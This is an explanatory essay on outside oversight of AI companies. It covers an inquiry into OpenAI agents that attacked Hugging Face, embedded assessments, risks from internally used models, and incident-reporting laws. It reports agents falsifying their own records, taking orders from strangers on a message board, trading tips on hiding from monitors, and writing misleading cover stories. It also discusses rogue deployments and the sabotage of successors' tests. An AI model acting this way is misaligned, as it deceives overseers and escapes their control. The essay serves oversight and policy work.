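The investigators wrote these limitations into their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these, and the total came to about 1,300. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set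 accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name. They had thought it meant a stage of some large project. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they might have published a confident account of a project phase that never existed.

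The investigators couldn't run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and more visits wouldn't have changed that. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking up a model that has just attacked another company is reasonable, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would attack again if its tasks were possible to complete or its instructions were clearer.

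Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because most were extremely long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described malicious behaviour without making clear that it was malicious.

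The investigators relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, even though it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They report seeing no specific case of it lying but aren't confident they would have caught one. They also say a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without it.

### What the inquiry could and couldn't establish

The inquiry is strong evidence about the events of that week. It established the approximate number of agents, how they divided up the work and why they attacked. The agents seemed to be looking for how the test scored them more than for its answer keys. The inquiry also found that agents in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) had falsified parts of their own records. These falsifications were small, obvious experiments. The investigators found no larger ones, but they might not have been able to detect one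 that succeeded.

The investigators can't explain where the behaviour came from. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board. Following this up was outside the inquiry's scope. If the researcher was right, OpenAI may have to change how it trains agents to work in teams, and better isolation during tests would solve only part of the problem.

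OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. The statement deserves considerable trust because three named people have staked their reputations on it, but it covers only conclusions about the seven questions. OpenAI cut some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model, for example. The investigators had agreed not to ask why the agents acted as they did in July, and that context may help a lot to explain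 it, even if it adds little about what the agents did.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It had little need of a fee, having said that month that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in half a year. The investigators couldn't have processed the transcripts without the free computing. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

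METR's need for future invitations threatens its independence more than money does. The investigators admit they knew their work might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Readers can reasonably trust those claims and put less weight on the report's praise for OpenAI's openness.

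### Complaints about the terms

OpenAI's staff disagreed about the inquiry too. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal in the article carried by the Hindustan Times. Tomek Korbak, a researcher whom OpenAI later fired, says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. Both could cite the outcome in support of their position, since the outside investigators saw a thousand unredacted transcripts but never saw how OpenAI had trained the model.

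In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. The one-week figure is nearly right. The formal period was 18 days, but almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had limited the period, whether it had refused anything the investigators requested, whether they had received data about the German wiki, and whether they had unrestricted access to logs for the whole operation.

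According to the inquiry's report, the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. The report doesn't list what they asked for and didn't get. A published list of requests, each marked as granted, partly granted or refused, would answer Blumenthal's question about refusals and reveal very little about OpenAI's technology.

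He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches and what role it had in overseeing the work with outside investigators. Directors who relied on executives for their own briefings would have had good reason to care how those executives limited the inquiry.

OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In it, the company describes hiring advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and says that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so the mention of them doesn't mean that they endorsed it.

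### Other ways in

METR and Redwood had another arrangement with OpenAI at almost the same time. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on the company's devices, which never left the building.

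OpenAI received a 61-page report on the vulnerabilities. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings, so readers know the summary is incomplete but can't judge how much the omissions matter. OpenAI also said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

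Earlier in the year, METR had obtained better publication terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a summary by METR, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. The public report has the same kind of statement about redactions as the Hugging Face inquiry. METR found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

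Four companies accepted this study together, which is an advantage because a company that refuses when its rivals agree looks bad, and because METR depends less on any one of them.

In October, Anthropic gave METR staff what it calls "employee-like access" to hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems, the Wall Street Journal reported. Elsewhere, evaluators usually have to justify each request. Anthropic's staff may share anything outside excluded categories such as model architectures, so METR can come across problems it didn't know to ask about.

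METR also reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judges whether the evidence is clear, whether the reasoning is sound and whether METR agrees with the main claims. But METR says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out certain non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. Readers could therefore mistake METR's agreement with the report for approval of its selection of evidence.

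### OpenAI's November agreements

Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September, but OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors give less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes that phrase from the announcement.

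Apollo got the fullest terms. It is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain publicly how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

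Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests and how well they capture behaviours such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That exclusion is awkward after the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents involved were copies of one such model.

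METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this arrangement is more limited than the one METR proposed in October. METR argued that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same kinds of questions would have. By focusing on one run, METR could miss a problem that arises in a smaller run, or only when agents from several runs interact.

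Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to inspection.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can use | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
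| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers, over six days | Any non-public detail, with a public statement on whether the cuts were important |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff, over three weeks | Sensitive findings, which the evaluators can't independently disclose |
| Four-company study | The most capable internal models and non-public evidence | Non-public evidence, but not METR's judgements |
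| METR at Anthropic | Offices, hardware, internal tools and staff | Model architectures and other excluded categories, even from METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, over four months | Confidential material, but Apollo can explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, their results and selected models, over six weeks | Results about internal-only models |

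*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves both the individual assessors and the staff they may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the wiki posts, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots", and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

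The complaint about Slack is strong because reports and test results contain what somebody thought worth recording, while a chat channel may show staff first asking whether anyone else has seen a problem. A company could fairly object to sharing all of Slack, which also contains salaries, gossip and design secrets, but it could give assessors only the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents.

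None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. The assessors will examine models, tests and monitoring. They won't check whether executives passed a warning to the board or launched a model before a required review, and it isn't clear who is responsible for doing so.

### Testing before a release

Outside evaluators most often see a model shortly before its release. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a typical case. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a version with its safety restrictions removed, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and said at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text.

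A legal team has an obvious reason to check for secrets. A communications team's job is to protect the company's image, so requiring its approval is harder to justify. Readers can't tell whether that team changed anything, though METR at least warns them about the approval in its note.

Twelve days after METR published that report, copies of the same model were on the message board with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR's test wasn't necessarily careless, since it was mainly meant to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and testing one model in isolation may reveal little about what over a thousand agents will do once they find each other. The other model in the attack was never meant for release, so oversight that relied only on pre-release tests would never have examined it.

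### Should outsiders see the designs?

Companies most want to protect model architectures, the designs that determine how a model processes information. A competitor who learns why a rival's model suddenly improved may save months of work. A few sentences can give the idea away, so even an evaluator who copies no files could leak it in conversation.

Evaluators also change jobs and get hacked. Ryan Greenblatt moved from Redwood to METR within months of the Hugging Face inquiry, and Reuters has reported that companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small nonprofit that holds the designs of four competing companies would be a very attractive target for hackers.

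But some of the risks depend on how the model is designed. The Hugging Face investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents had written down much of their reasoning. Balesni warned about models that write down less of it. An investigator could read a complete, unredacted transcript from such a model and still miss the plan. She might then report no sign of deception when she should have concluded that her method no longer worked.

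OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable", and some safety researchers, including people who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, had warned that technical changes could make a similar investigation harder in the future. In his letter, Blumenthal asked what OpenAI had done to assess how those changes would affect oversight.

The companies have the better argument about full designs, which evaluators don't need to see. But evaluators should be told what determines whether their tests can be trusted: whether the model can do more unwritten reasoning than the last one, roughly how much more, and whether the monitors still catch known bad behaviour. Two or three cleared people could see enough of the design to confirm the company's answers, and agree not to work for a competitor for a set period. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

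A blanket exception for architectures, like the one Anthropic has, is too broad if it also covers these answers. METR could then examine almost everything at Anthropic except the reason METR's usual evidence might have stopped being reliable.

### Better terms

The easiest improvement is to let evaluators say whether a redaction mattered. If they must always do so, readers can take a statement that no redaction mattered as evidence that nothing important is missing. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence when evaluators sometimes can't give one, as in the monitoring pilot. Apollo's right to explain a redaction's effect is better than a yes or no, because a redaction can leave one conclusion intact and make another impossible to check. Neither an explanation nor a yes or no covers evidence that the evaluator never saw.

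Secure reading rooms address the risk of theft. The monitoring pilot worked much like one, with escorts and devices that stayed in the building. But investigators have more trouble fixing errors once they leave the evidence behind. After leaving OpenAI's premises, the Hugging Face investigators added to their report one anecdote about an agent that seemed to agree to a risky experiment. Their notes didn't make clear whether they had confirmed that it went ahead, and they could only disclose the uncertainty in a footnote. The company should keep the room open until the report is final, with enough computing power to search the files. Otherwise investigators have to guess on their last day which facts they will need for the report.

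Government inspectors with legal powers could reduce the company's control further, because they wouldn't have to negotiate the questions or the dates covered. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, offers a model. It lets airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts because it needs their knowledge, but it decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions itself. An equivalent body could have investigated the Hugging Face attack from the first unauthorised message boards in May until the agents lost access to OpenAI's own systems.

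A government agency would need people who can interpret the transcripts, and AI companies pay such people far more than most governments do. It would also have secrets to protect and political superiors to please. It could hire METR or Redwood to do the analysis under its authority, and their next invitation would then no longer depend on the company they were investigating.

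## Models used only inside the company

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model because its developer decides to release it. The developer writes a system card, evaluators such as METR may test the model first, and after the launch customers complain and researchers look for weaknesses. If the company keeps a model for its own staff, it may never write a card, and the model has no outside users to complain about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that regulators can't reliably find out on their own which internal models exist.

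If the company sold the model that hid its mistakes in 6% of test runs, programmers would eventually find bugs it hadn't mentioned, and some would post about them. If only the company's engineers use the model, the same bugs end up in private code, and the engineers who find them tell their manager or nobody.

OpenAI's safety committee also loses leverage over models used only inside the company. It can delay a launch by asking for more data, but if no launch is planned, executives face no launch deadline for bringing the model to the committee.

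### What the models do in-house

Companies often relax the safeguards on models that only their staff use. According to Kwon and Casper, researchers work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to change experimental code or start training runs. Stix and colleagues expected internal models to have weaker safeguards because there are no customers to reassure, but they acknowledged in 2025 that they had no public evidence of what these models could access.

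METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists the dangers of using a model inside the company before its release. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage the company's research while pursuing goals of its own. A safety test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these if the company has already been using the model for months.

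AI companies increasingly use their models internally to build the next model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed about this. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agents' effort for every human workday. People still make the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies reported these figures themselves, and each company chooses what to measure.

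People read very little of what models do inside the company. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. That is one or two in every thousand, so the weekly total is between 50 and 100 million. Staff read about 50 of them. If a model hid mistakes in 6% of 50 million transcripts, that would be 3 million transcripts a week, and the company would depend almost entirely on other AI systems to detect them.

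A model that conceals its mistakes may also do more damage inside the company than it would as a product. If it helps write the safety test for its successor and doesn't mention a bug it left in the test, the successor may look safer than it is, and the company may then give the successor more work and less supervision. Pistillo and colleagues worry about a deliberate version of this, in which a misaligned agent influences its successor's training or sabotages the successor's tests, and each generation passes the problem on. They call this a "misalignment cycle" and see a significant chance that a company will unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent.

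METR assessed four companies' internal agents in February and March 2026 and concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made one that was hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change considerably within months.

### How long models stay inside

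Companies rarely say when their staff first used a model, so only a few gaps are on record.

| Model | Time inside first | What the dates mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 months | From internal availability to release |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech generator | Over a year | From completion in late 2022 to public availability in early 2024 |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | At least 6 weeks | From internal availability to public announcement |

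Stix and colleagues describe the two OpenAI cases. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), describes the third. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee who said that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT.

Three cases with different start and end points can't show whether the gaps are growing. But when progress is faster, a gap of the same length leaves the public model further behind the internal one. Pistillo and colleagues report that capabilities now double roughly every four months. At that rate, the internal model would be about 1.3 times as capable as the public one after six weeks and 2.8 times after six months. If capabilities doubled only once a year, it would be just 1.4 times as capable after six months. Developers could make these gaps much easier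 to track by giving the date of first internal use in each system card.

AI companies never release some of their models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that Meta used a system called TestGen-LLM only on Facebook and Instagram, and that Google's engineers have an internal coding assistant called "Gemini for Google". A more alarming example is the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which was also never meant for release.

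### The Axios report

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them.

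According to these sources, the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might still benefit from products for science, mathematics or business without access to the full model. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the first major stage of building a model, for one recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the stronger models exist or said whether their company is considering keeping them in-house.

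More than two dozen sources are strong evidence that this debate is happening, but much weaker evidence about the models themselves. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources had used the models, how many worked at each company or how many supported each claim, and some were outside both companies. Frightened employees may also be more likely to talk, so the article can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. The claim about cover stories comes without a named model, a test or a rate such as "30 runs in 500".

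Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. These on-the-record statements confirm the worry about control described in the account, but not the specific behaviour.

The first follow-up articles offer no independent confirmation or rebuttal of the Axios story. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* retells it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds reactions from Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to hear from the employees directly, and a commentator who said that people he knew at AI labs began changing their attitudes in June. Testimony to Congress would be more informative, because members could ask which model a witness meant and how she knew.

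If the companies keep their strongest models in-house, fewer criminals will be able to use them. But the companies' own agents would still be running, as they were before the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders would lose the tests and documents that come with a release.

### When oversight should begin

Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that can do the work of an AI researcher replaces a company's scarcest and most expensive labour. Selling access would give rivals the same help, which could cost the company more than it earns from sales in a market where the leader might take nearly everything.

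They want safeguards to start before internal use does:

- The company's safety policy would cover internal use and require tests for scheming before it begins.
- Written rules would say who may use the model and for what, with more access for those who need it.
- An internal team and an oversight board would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules.
- Cleared staff and government agencies would receive details of the model's capabilities and safeguards.
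- The company and the government would prepare emergency plans for a failure of all the other measures.

The paper suggests that governments could offer companies energy and better security in exchange for this openness. It predates most of the evidence from 2026, and its prediction that models would take over AI research has held up well so far. But the company itself would run most of the proposed measures, so executives could brief the board selectively and leave it as badly informed as boards are now.

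Kwon and Casper examined whether European, Californian and New York rules and a proposed US federal act, as they stood in January 2026, would fill the gap. They found weaknesses that all these measures shared to some degree.

The rules were written for products and mostly apply when a company releases a model. An internal model may go from experiment to daily use without anything that counts as a release. California and New York require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but some of their other requirements depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a term neither state defines.

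Internal models also keep changing. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on private code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could be far more capable, even if no single change was large enough to trigger a new assessment under the company's criteria.

The hardest problem is that a regulator needs to know what a company has built before it can tell whether the law applies, but it may have no power to ask until the law applies. The federal proposal would let officials request a model's code and training data, but a company could run a powerful internal model for years before officials knew to ask. The proposal's ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules covers only models that leave the company's custody.

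Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing between them. The law could apply once a model does work the company relies on or can reach sensitive systems. This test targets the right cases, but a regulator would struggle to check whether a model meets it. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, though it could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could also inspect continuous logs, or block a company's product releases until it complied with the rules on internal use, though blocking releases would not deter a company that had none planned.

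### What a report should contain

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed list of questions, in a paper for a 2026 workshop on AI governance research. They count a model as internally deployed if it does work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it. Stix and colleagues count only models that nobody outside the company can use, as do Kwon and Casper. The broader definition is better for this purpose, because a public version of Claude that writes Anthropic's code could do as much damage at the company as a secret one.

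To make the list, they reviewed earlier research on internal models and automated AI research, checked what system cards already contain, and weighed the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure. They dropped some candidates, including the number of internal models running at once. They relied on their own judgement, since they didn't test whether the answers would help a regulator catch problems.

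| Category | What the developer would disclose | What they would ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of the computing for running models in-house that goes to them; how their abilities differ from public models' | How their abilities differ |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long they work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | The share that an expert reviews |
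| Safety measures | Safeguards in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | The safeguards in place |
| Governance | Banned uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; what behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices; who has access | The behaviour it watches for and its planned response |

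According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview and reported a large jump in its hacking ability before any release. In its April 2026 risk report, the company said staff had used the model widely in the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic had also set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use.

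The 24-hour window shows that a check came before wide use and that it was short. None of these facts shows how much of the model's work on the training process an expert reviewed, or how long the model worked unsupervised. By November, Anthropic had disclosed how many flagged transcripts its staff read each week, which comes closer to showing how much human review took place.

A count of reviews doesn't show whether the reviewers catch anything. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as code with a back door, among the agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. US airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Apollo has tested some of both companies' automated monitors this way, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because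 it carries out outside assessments like those the paper recommends.

They would also measure how long a company takes to act. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of alerts could make such delays much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take about two years to read, though a company would presumably find more readers in an emergency.

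### Secrets and paperwork

Companies can fairly object that publishing all this would reveal trade secrets. METR conceded in January 2025 that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection against theft.

Companies could give the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as with other design secrets. Kwon and Casper note that officials already handle commercial secrets in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, though companies could still fear disclosure under public-records laws. The figures on human review hardly need that protection, because knowing that reviewers missed 12 of 100 planted flaws wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

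The burden on research is harder to judge. Some of the proposed tests are expensive and difficult to run reliably, and internal models change so often that researchers could spend a lot of time describing them. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change and otherwise every 90 days. They cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that a report's length should depend on how much the risk has grown, so if it had barely grown, the report would need to do little more than confirm that the last one still holds. Charnock and colleagues expect setting up the system to be the main burden, which is plausible, but they did not estimate its size.

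A confidential report can also be false. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic, because a record can embarrass a company only if somebody eventually sees the evidence behind it. When Congress asked OpenAI to count its incidents, OpenAI responded with references to public documents.

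Outside assessors can check some of the claims. METR's company-wide study didn't depend on a release, and METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But in the first study, any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it. Pistillo and colleagues object that in METR's most extensive assessment to date, most of the decisive evidence was redacted and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that assessors take serious or unresolved concerns to the board, so directors could hear about an internal model without waiting for a launch.

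A duty to report, like a duty to announce tests, might discourage companies from examining their own practices. A fixed list of questions reduces that risk, because a company that hasn't run a test has to say so. Anthropic has already admitted that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review steps, and a regulator who read that would know to ask for those evaluations next.

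## What the law requires to be reported, and when

A handful of laws, most of them new, determine whether a regulator reads an admission like that. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The EU AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025. US securities rules add a separate duty for companies with listed shares.

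All of these laws rely on the company to recognise that something reportable has happened. A company can therefore meet every deadline and still not report an event that officials would have wanted to know about.

### Who must report what

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Any frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | No, but anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
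| California SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | No | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, from when the provider becomes aware | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
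| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Any frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from deciding that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, but yearly totals from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Any frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | The state emergency agency and attorney general | No, but yearly totals from 2029 | As in New York |
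| US securities rules | Companies with listed shares | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days from deciding that it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes | No fixed amount |

The three state laws share most of their wording. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The EU act presumes that its strictest duties apply from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much. But the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have those duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

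All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold and did not report an incident would break the law but would not face a fine under it.

The fines are also small for the companies that do face them. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

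The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are the only filings in the table that are required even when nothing has gone wrong, so they are a regulator's best chance of hearing about a dangerous model that no outsider has used. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and California lets it choose another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois will require similar summaries, but the state will have to agree to any change of schedule.

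An incident report to any of the three states can be very short. The forms will require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The laws don't require the date the company discovered the incident, so an official may be unable to tell from the report whether it is late. The European code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

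### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same list:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
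- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

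These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 also covers weight thefts that lead to property damage, and it is hard to see why the reporting chapter does not.

Only the deception category can cover a near miss, but the hypothetical model that hid its mistakes in 6% of runs would probably not qualify. The company could argue that it had designed those 500 tasks to elicit this behaviour, and a few hidden bugs are far less serious than 50 deaths. California could still receive the finding in a quarterly summary if the company had included it in an assessment of internal risk.

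From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which probably affects what developers report to the state more than the other three do.

The EU act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers to report these incidents "without undue delay". Exact deadlines for the models Article 55 covers come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply, though press and legal summaries sometimes attribute these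 deadlines to the act.

The code gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta declined to in 2025, which left it with the vaguer standard in Article 55.

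The securities rule, which the SEC adopted in 2023, produces the fastest public disclosure, but its purpose is to protect investors. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so one that alarmed a company's safety team but cost the company nothing might never qualify. The company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and the US attorney general can postpone publication to protect national security or public safety. The rule covers Alphabet, Meta and, since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic. OpenAI had no listed shares when the incidents of May to July took place.

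### The German wiki

The wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with messages in May and June 2026 shows how much reporting depends on the law's definitions. Under SB 53, only the deception category could apply. The case for applying it is that the agents exchanged tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, as Nolan reported, while doing research tasks rather than a test of whether they would deceive anyone. But the category also requires a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which posts on a largely dormant site for programmers hardly demonstrate.

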